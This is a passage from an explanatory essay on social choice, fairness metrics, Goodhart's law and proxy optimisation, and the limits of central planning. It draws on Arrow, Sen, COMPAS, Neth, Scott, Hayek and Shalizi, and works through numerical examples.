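The condition about pairs looks like the easiest to give up, but under a points system, which breaks it, people can alter the result by adding an option that has no chance of winning. Suppose a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. Three voters rank the clinic first, the bus second and the park third, while two rank the bus first, the park second and the clinic third. The bus wins with seven points to the clinic's six. If the council drops the park, which nobody ranked first, the clinic beats the bus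 by three votes to two, even though no voter has changed their mind about which of the two they prefer.

Arrow's theorem still allows majority voting to produce a consistent ranking in some cases. If the councillors disagree only about how much to spend on a clinic, and each prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, majority voting produces no cycle as long as the number of voters is odd. But a planner cannot assume that the public has a consistent ranking to use as an objective.

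### What richer information allows

The economist Amartya Sen replied that Arrow's rules use too little information. Rankings show that Ana prefers the clinic, but not whether she is seriously ill or would merely find it convenient. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen showed that the theorem still holds if we can measure how strongly each person prefers each option but cannot compare one person's welfare with another's. Allowing such comparisons makes several rules possible.

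Here are some invented welfare scores that fit the councillors' rankings:

| Option | Ana | Ben | Cara | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 5 | 4 | 7 | 16 | 4 |
| Bus | 3 | 10 | 6 | 19 | 3 |
| Park | 2 | 8 | 8 | 18 | 2 |

A council that wants the highest total will choose the bus, while one that wants to help whoever ends up worst off as much as possible will choose the clinic. Neither rule produces a cycle or needs a dictator, but the council still has to decide which to use.

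Critics have doubted that anyone can compare welfare between people. Sen answered that rough comparisons are often enough. Suppose the council isn't sure that one of Ben's points represents as much welfare as one of Ana's or Cara's. If each of his points is worth k of theirs, the totals are 12 + 4k for the clinic, 9 + 10k for the bus and 10 + 8k for the park. The bus has the highest total whenever k is above one half, so the council can choose it without knowing k exactly.

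Sen's reply weakens the claim that nobody can reasonably combine different people's interests. It also shows that when the Oregon commissioners averaged their scores, they assumed a given number meant the same thing from each member, although one member's 7 might have expressed the same opinion as another's 5. The same assumption matters when developers average many people's judgements to train an AI system. QALYs also rely on comparisons between people. Planners count a year of full health as 1 for everybody because they think people should count equally, not because they have measured how much each person enjoys it.

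### When two kinds of fairness conflict

Richer information about welfare does not settle every conflict over fairness. Some American courts use formulas to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined one such formula, COMPAS, and found that among defendants who were not arrested again, it had labelled Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk label was about equally likely to be right for both groups.

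An example with two groups of 1,000 people shows how both statements can be true. In the first group, 500 people would be arrested again, and in the second, 300 would. In both groups, 60% of the people a formula flags would be arrested again (a precision of 0.6), and the formula misses 40% of those who would be (a miss rate of 0.4).

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would be arrested again | 500 | 300 |
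| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Would not be arrested again | 500 | 700 |
| False-alarm rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 120 ÷ 700 ≈ 17% |

An innocent person in the first group is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova expressed the relationship as an identity in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If p is the proportion of a group who would be arrested again, known as its base rate, then:

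false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate, only the first term can differ. Unequal base rates then lead to unequal false-alarm rates, unless every flag is correct or the formula never flags anyone correctly. Officials could reduce the first group's false-alarm rate to 17% while keeping precision at 0.6, but the formula would then miss 74% of the people in that group who would be arrested again.

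Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for scores that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They required a score of 30% to mean a 30% chance of rearrest in every group. They also required the average score to be the same in every group among people who are later rearrested, and among people who are not. A formula can meet all these requirements only if the groups have the same rearrest rate or its predictions are perfect.

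More accurate prediction can reduce the conflict. With a precision of 0.9 and a miss rate of 0.1, the false-alarm rates would be 10% and about 4%. Until then, officials have to decide which errors matter most, which depends partly on how they use the predictions. A false alarm is much worse if it keeps someone in jail than if it leads to an offer of help with housing.

### Whether calculation makes trade-offs visible

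Replacing the formula with a judge would not remove the conflict, because Chouldechova's identity applies to anyone who sorts people into high and low risk. A judge who relies on instinct also has a false-alarm rate for each group, but usually nobody has calculated it. This is a good argument for calculation, because people often have to make trade-offs either way and can argue about them more sensibly when they know what the trade-offs are.

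John Kitzhaber, the physician and state senator who led Oregon's reform, defended it by telling a group of doctors that Americans already paid for intensive care for newborn babies while neglecting care during pregnancy. "We are rationing by default, unguided by any social policy," he said, as quoted in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Medical System's Emergency Surgeon*. What happened to the 1990 list gives his argument some support. Because the Commission had published its ranking of ectopic pregnancy, critics could object to it, and the Commission then changed its method.

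However, a published ranking can depend on value judgements that look like technical choices. Economists often discount future benefits, counting a year of health less the later it comes. Baker shows that at a rate of 5% a year, five years of life that begin 55 years from now count as only about 0.31 of a year. Oregon did not discount, but if it had used this rate, a unit of benefit from capping a tooth would have cost roughly $135, and one from surgery for ectopic pregnancy roughly $310, because most of the woman's 48 years lie far in the future. The dental work would then have ranked well above the operation, and few members of the public would have known to ask about the discount rate.

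People can also see a trade-off without having a say in it. Oregon held 47 community meetings to find out what residents valued in health care, but Hans and Hall report that 56% of participants worked in the health industry and fewer than 10% had incomes below the poverty line. People already on Medicaid stood to lose some treatments so that others could gain insurance, while privately insured Oregonians kept their cover. Medicaid patients could look up which treatments they might lose, but they had much less influence over the list of treatments than the doctors who helped write it.

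## Choosing what to measure

A council that has agreed on its aim, and on how to weigh different people's interests, still needs to tell whether it is achieving that aim. Health, education and safety are hard to observe directly, so officials use proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for what they care about, such as hospital visits, test scores or road injuries. Proxies are often sensible, since a school without tests would struggle to find out which pupils need help. But a proxy that tracks a goal well can stop tracking it when people try hard to improve the number.

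### Measures under pressure

In 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart and his colleagues at the Bank of England found that the amount of money in Britain had a fairly stable relationship with incomes and interest rates. If the relationship held, the Bank could control the growth of money by changing interest rates, and in 1971 it stopped limiting bank lending directly. Banks then competed so hard for deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. This raised the measured amount of money without anyone buying more. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper he first gave in 1975, Goodhart (1984) called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy".

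At that conference Goodhart proposed what became Goodhart's law, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when officials try to use it for control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes this as a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited evidence. Central banks in several countries had each chosen to target the measure of money whose past relationship to incomes was most stable. By 1975 many such relationships had failed, but the failures seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen.

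Oil prices and inflation had also risen sharply, which could have disrupted any of these relationships. Chance may have contributed too. If officials choose the measure with the best record out of five, that record probably overstates its reliability a little, and the measure will do worse later even if nobody puts pressure on it. That would explain why a chosen measure fell back to the level of the others, but not why it did worse than they did. Pressure explains that better, although evidence from a handful of countries in one turbulent period cannot prove it.

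The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated a similar law in 1976. He thought that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more they will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. His claim about distortion goes further than Goodhart, because the activity may end up worse than it was before anyone measured it.

One of Campbell's examples was the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that a police force solves. Under pressure to raise it, some officers did not record a complaint until they had solved the crime, which corrupted the statistic. A burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, some that he hadn't committed. A false confession corrupts justice as well, because the police stop looking for the real burglar.

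In Texarkana, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on how much each child's test score improved. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought such tests could be a good guide to what pupils know as long as teachers aim at general competence. An employment office judged its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, so they concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help.

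Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. His examples show that corruption happens, but not how often, and people are more likely to write about a measure that went wrong than one that kept working. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's popular version of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is too strong because it allows no exceptions. Britain's kidney exchange tries to arrange as many transplants as possible, and the number of transplants is still a good measure of its success, partly because doctors also check how long the kidneys last.

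### How a proxy fails when nobody cheats

The police officers and the contractors were gaming the measure, but a proxy can also fail when everyone is honest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) show this with a mathematical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They were thinking of AI systems, but the model applies just as well to a school or a government department.

In the model, the state of the world is a list of features, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The true value of a state depends on all the features, but the proxy includes only some of them. An optimiser, which could be a machine or an organisation, keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

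Their example is a website that recommends articles and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The site gets a score for each, and its true value is the sum of the four scores. To represent users' limited attention, the example assumes that the squares of the scores cannot add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, the measure that the site optimises, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

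Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16. The website is optimised only for revenue and engagement. Raising these scores first uses up spare attention, then takes it from diversity and well-being. If the two scores in each pair stay equal, the total rises to 20 when all four scores are 5. Optimisation continues past that point, until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than if the designers had left the website alone.

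A short argument shows why the unmeasured features end up so low:

1. Suppose the optimiser has reached the highest possible proxy score while some unmeasured feature is still above its lowest possible level.
2. Reducing that feature a little frees some resources and leaves the proxy score unchanged.
3. The optimiser can spend those resources on a measured feature, which raises the proxy score.
4. So the score was not the highest possible after all.

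If the process settles, every unmeasured feature must be at its minimum. The optimiser takes resources from diversity and well-being because the proxy gives them no weight.

### When the loss is real

A world in which every unmeasured feature is at its minimum may be better than the one people started with. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth shows this with a smaller example. People care about two things, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, and neither x nor y can fall below zero. The limit on resources is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of happiness or beauty doubles the resources that feature uses.

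Because additional units become so expensive, it is best to have equal amounts of both. Then 2^x = 2^y = 10, so x and y are each about 3.32 and true value is about 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so suppose people maximise happiness alone. They end with y = 0 and 2^x = 19, which makes x about 4.25. The table shows one route to that point from a start at (3, 3):

| Stage | Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
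|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Some beauty given up | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| More beauty given up | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| No beauty left | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every stage, but true value rises and then falls to well below where it began. In the last stage, people give up one unit of beauty for 0.08 units of happiness. If they had started at (2, 2), where true value is 4, they would have reached the same final point, and true value would have risen by 0.25.

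Neth uses the example to revise Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem. They proved that optimising any incomplete proxy can make things arbitrarily bad, given a condition called Compactness. Roughly, the condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than any standard you set. Neth thinks this is too weak, because a loss is guaranteed only if some unmeasured feature can fall low enough. The example meets Compactness, yet people who start at (2, 2) gain, because beauty cannot fall below zero. Neth also thinks the condition is too strong, because it excludes any scale of value that has a lowest point, and a proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

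He proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every best possible state, at least one unmeasured feature is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: at least one unmeasured feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Maximising the proxy cannot lead to the best state if Minimal Balance holds, and it eventually leaves people worse off than when they started if Actual Balance holds. In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever people start, because the best state includes some beauty. Actual Balance holds if they start at (3, 3), since no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails if they start at (2, 2).

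In other cases, a proxy does no harm. If beauty counts twice as much as happiness and the only limit is x + y ≤ 5, people who maximise beauty alone will reach the best state. That state contains no happiness, so Minimal Balance fails.

Neth's argument depends heavily on Actual Balance. Once the model has shown that unmeasured features end up at their minimum, the condition is close to the claim that this would be bad. But it gives people a practical question to ask about their own case. Neth imagines a university department that maximises its number of publications. Its members can ask whether the department would be worse than it is now if every paper were as insignificant as possible, however many there were, and most academics would say that it would.

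These results are about the long run and don't establish how long the decline takes. The proxy may do a lot of good first. The model also leaves out uncertainty, people who game the measure, and outside events that might interrupt the process. A hospital that adopts a waiting-time target for two years may never get near the point at which everything it doesn't measure is at its minimum. It can still do harm before then, as the table shows, but the theorems don't predict when it will begin.

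### Medical spending as a measure of need

Some proxies mislead from the start, before anyone tries to optimise them. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of an algorithm that American health organisations used to find patients likely to need complex care and offer them extra help. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for need. Sicker people usually cost more to treat, but *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* explains that spending also depends on whether people can get care. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than equally sick white patients, and the algorithm gave them lower risk scores.

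Suppose two patients have the same illness and each needs $10,000 of treatment next year. One lives near a clinic and gets all of it, while the other can't take time off work and gets $6,000 worth. An algorithm that predicts spending perfectly will score them at $10,000 and $6,000. If extra help goes only to patients who score above $8,000, the one who is already missing treatment won't get that help.

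Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the algorithm's bias could raise the share of Black patients among those offered extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They calculated this figure and did not observe it in a hospital that had changed its measure. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the researchers studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre and said their findings might not apply elsewhere. They later developed a fairer and more accurate version of the algorithm.

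An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the fault. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. The dispute over COMPAS, the formula for predicting rearrest, was about how prediction errors fell on different groups. The health care algorithm would have chosen the wrong patients even if its cost predictions had been perfect.

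The algorithm's developers had in effect inferred patients' needs from their behaviour. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) criticises the similar assumption that people's values can be read from their behaviour. She cites the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's account of cockfights in Bali, where a man might stake a large part of his yearly income at even odds on a bird that was clearly going to lose. He was showing loyalty to his allies and saving face, and he may have bet well by that standard, though an analyst who measured his winnings would call him irrational.

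### When the measure becomes the goal

People can also come to care about the measure itself, in place of the richer goal they began with. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture. For example, someone buys a step counter to get healthier, and a year later they are pacing round the kitchen at midnight to reach 10,000 steps, although going to bed would be better for their health. Nobody is paying them to do it, and they aren't deceiving anyone.

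Organisations can do this too. When critics accused the Texarkana contractors of teaching the test, the contractors replied that everyone had agreed to define the goal as better scores on that test. By that definition, they had succeeded. The schools presumably wanted children who could read and do arithmetic, but the contract did not include that goal.

Neth thinks his results help explain what is wrong with value capture, because a person who maximises a simplified goal will eventually lose some of what they originally cared about. This explains the harm as long as they still care about what they lost. But a person's values may change, and Neth's model keeps true value fixed. Carissimo and Korecki allow for such change in their process limit, since optimising can alter people's idea of what is best as well as the things they measure. Someone who no longer cares about sleep won't feel they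 have lost anything by staying up, and a friend who disagrees has to appeal to the person's earlier values or to a view about which values are better.

Not every change of this kind is a loss. A woman who takes up running for her health may find that she loves trying to beat her own time, and the new interest makes her life better. It becomes a problem if she runs on an injured knee because she is paying attention only to her time. Similarly, a teacher can enjoy seeing test scores rise without harm, as long as the teacher would still notice a child who had stopped asking questions.

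### More measures, new measures and stopping

The obvious remedy is to measure more things, but people rarely know when they have measured everything that matters. Neth's example is an exception because it has only two features, so measuring beauty would complete the proxy. Campbell described Soviet factories whose managers made only the largest nails when their targets were in tonnes, and only the smallest when the targets counted nails. Using both targets would rule out both tricks. But suppose builders need 1,000 nails of each of three sizes, weighing 2, 6 and 10 grams per nail. Those 3,000 nails weigh 18 kilograms in total, so a factory could meet both targets exactly by making 3,000 6-gram nails and none of the other two sizes.

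Even so, the second target helps. A third of the nails are now the right ones, and the manager has less room to cheat. Extra measures are most useful when their errors differ. A health service could count operations, operating hours and spending on surgeons, and none of the three would show that patients were getting no better.

Another remedy is to change the measure as circumstances change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the true value it adds per extra unit of resources. In Neth's example, when happiness is 4 and beauty is 2, a small increase in happiness uses four times as many resources as the same increase in beauty, so people should stop pursuing happiness and turn to beauty. In the general model, the optimiser works only on the most and least sensitive features at each stage and keeps the others fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this eventually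 reaches the best possible state.

Neth objects that the theorem requires people to know how much every feature matters at every stage. If they knew that, they would hardly need a proxy. They also cannot easily hold a feature fixed if they cannot measure it. The theorem still usefully describes what a good manager attempts with less information. A hospital that has cut its waiting times from a year to a month probably gains less from cutting them again than from turning to something it has neglected.

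Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if an optimiser might sacrifice a great deal of something unmeasured for a tiny improvement in the proxy, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once. They get a better result by assuming that the optimiser wastes nothing and that it changes the world slowly compared with how often people can correct it. A school that reviews its tests every five years does not meet the second assumption if its teachers learn to teach to a new test within a year.

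Changing the measure is also politically risky. Critics may accuse officials of moving the goalposts, and sometimes they will be right, because officials who miss a target have a reason to replace it with an easier one. Neth defends moving the goalposts when people have discovered a fault in the proxy. The two cases would be easier to tell apart if officials had said beforehand what would make them change the measure.

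People can also put less pressure on a measure. Developers who train AI systems on proxies face the same problem, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several studies that propose limiting how hard a system optimises. In a police force, this might mean discussing the clearance rate at a meeting instead of tying promotions to it. Officers would have less reason to corrupt the figure, though they might also have less reason to solve crimes.

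Neth's most modest remedy is to pursue the best proxy available, stop when things start getting worse, and look for a better proxy. People who started at (2, 2) could raise happiness to 4 using only spare resources, which would bring true value to 6. If they stopped when true value began to fall, they would keep most of that gain instead of ending at 4.25. They only need to know whether things are improving, not exactly how good they are.

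It can be hard to know whether a measure is doing harm. The effects may take years to appear, and by then they may be hard to separate from the effects of other changes. If a town's children become less healthy after its schools adopt a test target, the cause may be the target or a new fast-food restaurant. Institutions may also have legal or political reasons to keep using a measure after they notice the harm. And if value capture has led people to care only about the number, they will see no reason to stop using it.

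### Signs of failure that appear in time

If each improvement in a proxy takes more effort than the last, that is a warning, and people should check what they are sacrificing for it. In Neth's example, the final stages add very little happiness and destroy most of the beauty. Rising effort does not prove that a proxy is failing, since the last few cases of a disease may be hard to prevent and still worth preventing. But a school that works twice as hard for one more point on a test should look at what its pupils have stopped doing.

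A second measure that carries no reward can give a clearer warning. Campbell noticed that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the voting figures, even though officials took elaborate precautions against electoral fraud and very few against false census returns. He thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while for decades hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. A school could likewise give a small sample of pupils a different test each year and reward nobody for the results. If scores rise on the official test and stay flat on the other, teachers are probably teaching to the test. The check will stop working if the school starts to pay bonuses for scores on the second test.

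Outsiders are often better placed to look for faults. An outside evaluator discovered what the Texarkana contractors were doing, and the Seattle teachers' union acted as watchdog in a later experiment of the same kind. The union's own interests may have made it quick to find fault with contractors, but a watchdog with such a motive is useful as long as others can check what it finds.

Analysts can sometimes catch a bad proxy before anyone acts on it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested a method for this on 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, with equal numbers of Black and white patients. It compared total costs with two other possible measures of need, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions, and concluded that a sample of this size is enough to identify the measure that produces the least bias. However,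 the method can compare only the measures and groups that analysts think to include.

The hardest failures to catch are slow ones in things that nobody records. If a school drops music to make time for arithmetic, it will see better arithmetic scores by the summer, but the effect of losing music may not show until the pupils are adults, if at all. Monitoring won't reveal that within the year, but before setting the target the school can list what it does not measure and ask whether it would accept losing any of those things entirely.

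## Describing people and places in a model

To calculate a plan, people need a measure and also a model of which actions have which effects. Every model leaves out most of the world. Omissions can make a model easier to use, just as a bus map is easier to read without every tree on it. An omission becomes a fault when the missing thing would have changed the result.

### A forest that matched its tables

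The political scientist James C. Scott (1998), in *Seeing Like a State*, tells how officials in Prussia and Saxony simplified their forests from about 1765. Wood was running short, and the rulers wanted a steady income from timber. Foresters had been dividing each forest into equal plots and cutting one a year, but equal plots did not hold equal amounts of wood. They replaced this method in stages:

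1. They counted trees. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and they tagged every tree they passed. An assistant who set out with 300 nails of one colour and returned with 80 had passed 220 trees of that size.
2. Mathematicians calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained, and checked the figures against real trees. Foresters could then estimate the timber in a whole forest from tables.
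3. Foresters replanted the forest to suit the tables. They cleared the underbrush and dead wood, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows.
4. The first planting, mostly of Norway spruce, did extremely well. It reversed the decline in the wood supply, and the profits were so high that few people wanted the mixed forest back.
5. The second planting did worse. Scott quotes the forester Richard Plochmann, who put the loss of production at 20% to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce.

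The first spruces apparently grew so well because they were living off soil that the old forest had built up. The foresters had cleared away the dead wood that housed many of the insects, birds and mammals that helped renew the soil. Pests that fed on spruce multiplied, and storms could flatten a whole stand of same-age trees. Foresters later put up nesting boxes and brought in ant colonies, which local schoolchildren looked after.

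Peasants suffered much sooner, because the old forest had given them grazing, food and medicines. The foresters had not been trying to provide those things, so this loss resembles the neglect of features that a proxy doesn't measure. The damage to the soil was a different kind of mistake, because it reduced the supply of timber, the one thing the foresters were trying to produce.

Plochmann's figure compares later spruce with the first spruce, so it shows that the foresters could not rely on the first result. A single crop might take 80 years to mature, so the people who planted the first spruce did not live to see how later crops grew. The figure doesn't show that the foresters would have got more timber by leaving the forest alone. Suppose the mixed forest had produced 100 units of timber and the first spruce planting 150. A fall of 30% would leave 105, still slightly more than before,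 though the foresters would also have had to pay for fertiliser and insecticide.

The foresters wanted a forest that officials could count and manage from a distance, a quality Scott calls "legibility". Governments have made people legible too, with censuses, permanent surnames and standard weights. Scott does not object to this in general, because governments need such information for public health and relief for the poor. In his view, the worst disasters, such as forced resettlement in Tanzania, also require an uncritical faith in planning, an authoritarian state, and a society too weak to resist it.

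### Whether a planner can know enough

Economists had already spent decades arguing about how much a central planner could know. After the First World War, the Austrian philosopher and economist Otto Neurath proposed planning in kind, which means comparing plans by the goods and living conditions they would produce, without using money.

Ludwig von Mises answered in 1920 that this could not work. As Cockshott explains, Mises considered three bases for economic decisions: planning in kind, a unit such as labour time, and market prices, of which he thought only prices would work. One of his examples was a railway. Building it takes steel and labour, and running it may save coal and horses, but planners cannot subtract tonnes of steel from horses. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, Mises also argued that machines and materials could have no genuine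 market prices without private ownership of the means of production, so a socialist planner would have no such prices to calculate with.

Linear programming later weakened this argument. In the diet problem, the calculation gave a value for an extra unit of iron, even though no shop sold iron separately. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, who developed linear programming independently of Dantzig, showed that planners could calculate similar values for steel or machine time. But the planners still had to decide how much each finished product was worth, and they needed data on everything else.

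In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a way to plan an economy with less data. A planning board would announce prices, and managers of state firms would use the cheapest methods at those prices. The board would then raise the price of any good that ran short and lower the price of any that piled up. Lange thought the board could find workable prices by trial and error, much as a market does.

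Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected that economists were solving the wrong problem. Finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic if somebody had all the relevant information, but nobody does. Much of this information is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. It may be out of date by the time anyone reports it.

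Statistics are a poor way to send such knowledge to a centre, because statisticians have to group together things that differ. A ministry's table might show 40 idle lorries and 40 loads waiting, but if half the lorries are at the other end of the country and the rest can't carry milk, the dairies still have no lorries they can use.

Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to "the man on the spot". That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices supply that knowledge. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, even if they don't know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it. Lange's board would also send out prices, so his proposal avoids part of the objection. However, the board would have to notice every shortage itself, and it could not react to differences between goods it had put in the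 same category.

Market prices leave things out too. The price of timber did not reflect the condition of the soil, and high profits encouraged foresters to keep planting spruce. Scott says his conclusions apply to markets as well as bureaucracies. Hayek gives a good reason not to centralise every decision, but people who follow prices can still ruin a forest.

A planner also has to deal with people who hide the facts. A factory manager who admits to having spare machines may get a higher target next year. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, observes that there is no good mathematical way to deal with such lies. Even honest data can take a lot of work to prepare. Said (2016), in *Optimizing things in the USSR*, repeats the complaint of one researcher on Soviet planning that he spent 90% of his time cleaning data and only 10% on modelling.

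### How much work the calculation takes

Shalizi then asks what would happen if the planners had perfect data. They would still have to calculate the plan. For a linear programme with n variables and m constraints, the best general guarantee he cites is that the number of steps grows in proportion to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε),

where ε is the error the planners will accept. If the number of constraints grows in step with the number of variables, the work grows as n^3.5. A thousand times as many variables then takes 1,000^3.5 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁰ times as much work.

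The economist Alec Nove reported that the Soviet Union had 12 million products in 1983. In 2012 a good commercial program could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan must treat the same product in two places as two goods. With 1,000 places there are 12 billion variables, and the solving time rises from one second to about 3 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or roughly a thousand years.

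Accepting a rougher plan saves little work. Allowing an error of 1% instead of 0.1% reduces the work by only a third, because the work grows with the logarithm of the precision required. As far as anyone knows, calculating only prices and leaving the rest to firms is just as hard. Planners could split the economy into parts and calculate each separately, but the parts compete for the same workers and materials. Shalizi points out that each part would then behave much like a firm, and the parts would need something like a market to coordinate them.

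Some of his readers replied that the computer scientist Paul Cockshott had already shown that planning was feasible. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* recounts a Soviet economist's claim that the world's whole population would need millions of years to solve the equations for Ukraine's plan alone. Cockshott's answer relies on the table of inputs being sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero, because most goods need only a few inputs. A baker, for example, uses flour and yeast but no ball bearings.

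A small example shows how his kind of method works. Suppose each tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, and each tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel. The planners want 100 tonnes of each left over for other uses. They start by guessing that they need to produce 100 tonnes of each, then keep adding what the last guess would use up:

| Round | Steel (100 + 0.1 × coal) | Coal (100 + 0.5 × steel) |
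|---|---|---|
| First guess | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 150 |
| 2 | 115 | 155 |
| 3 | 115.5 | 157.5 |
| 4 | 115.75 | 157.75 |

The exact answer is about 115.8 tonnes of steel and 157.9 of coal. If each good has k inputs on average, the computation for n goods is proportional to k × n × log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error, so a thousand times as many goods takes only about a thousand times as much computation.

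In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi accepts the arithmetic but says it solves a different problem, because Cockshott's method adds up what a plan requires once somebody has the plan. The planners in the example have already decided how much steel and coal they want, and there is only one way to make each. Real planners have to choose both the amounts and the methods. If an electric furnace would use less coal and more power, the best choice depends on how scarce coal and power are, which depends on the rest of the plan.

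Shalizi is right about that, but his thousand years is not a firm forecast either. The formula gives an upper limit for any linear programme of a given size, and solvers often do much better on particular problems. They have also become much faster. The mathematician Martin Grötschel noted that a standard production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Shalizi says that the difficulty is one of scale, not principle, and that planning works when the data are good, the objective is clear and the problem is limited enough. As computers improve, larger problems will meet that last condition.

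Better solvers won't remove the other difficulties. Factories have fixed costs, which linear models can't represent and which can make a problem far harder to solve. Somebody also has to define the goods. A contributor to *A startling quotation from Engels*, a mailing-list discussion, noted that a billion variables need a billion definitions, including thousands for apples alone, and that people would have to keep revising the list as products changed. More computing power therefore makes Hayek's argument about data more important than the argument about calculation.

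### Whether AI moves local knowledge to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI could weaken Hayek's argument too. They expect AI to turn more local knowledge into data that can be sent elsewhere, and to let a headquarters process more data at once. Hayek's shopkeeper knew which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream. Walmart can now look for such patterns in its sales records from an office in Arkansas.

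They model a company with N outlets, each with a manager. Headquarters can keep track of K of them. Coordination by headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and α is the fraction of that value (before the multiplication) that the manager could achieve alone. If knowledge cannot leave the manager, it is better for managers to own their outlets. If knowledge can travel and the outlets are alike, central ownership is certain to be better when

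λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.5. If headquarters can track only 20, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 7.6 to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters track all 100, a multiplier just above 1.5 is enough.

The evidence comes mostly from older technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Between 1977 and 2007, businesses with a single shop fell from about half of American retail to about a third. This suggests information technology can help large chains, but chains also buy goods more cheaply. None of this evidence shows what more capable AI would do.

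Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that the same argument can support the opposite conclusion. In a franchise, headquarters holds much of the knowledge about marketing and suppliers that is hard to write down, while the local work is already in a manual. If AI makes headquarters' knowledge available to anyone, a café owner may no longer need the franchise. Which effect is stronger depends on who holds the scarce knowledge and who can afford the AI, and the model cannot determine either.

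Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that some knowledge will be hard to turn into data, especially knowledge about rare situations. Recording what people did is also different from knowing why they did it. Sales records can show that nobody bought peppermint ice cream in March, but a shopkeeper may know that the one family who liked it was away for a funeral and will be back.

People might also stop acquiring the knowledge that AI systems draw on. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) explains that people usually learn general facts and facts about their own situation together. A farmer who studies why her lower field floods also learns something about drainage that her neighbours can use. If an app tells her what to plant, she has less reason to study the flooding. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) show mathematically that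 if advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their own learning, general knowledge can eventually disappear, even though each person keeps getting good advice.

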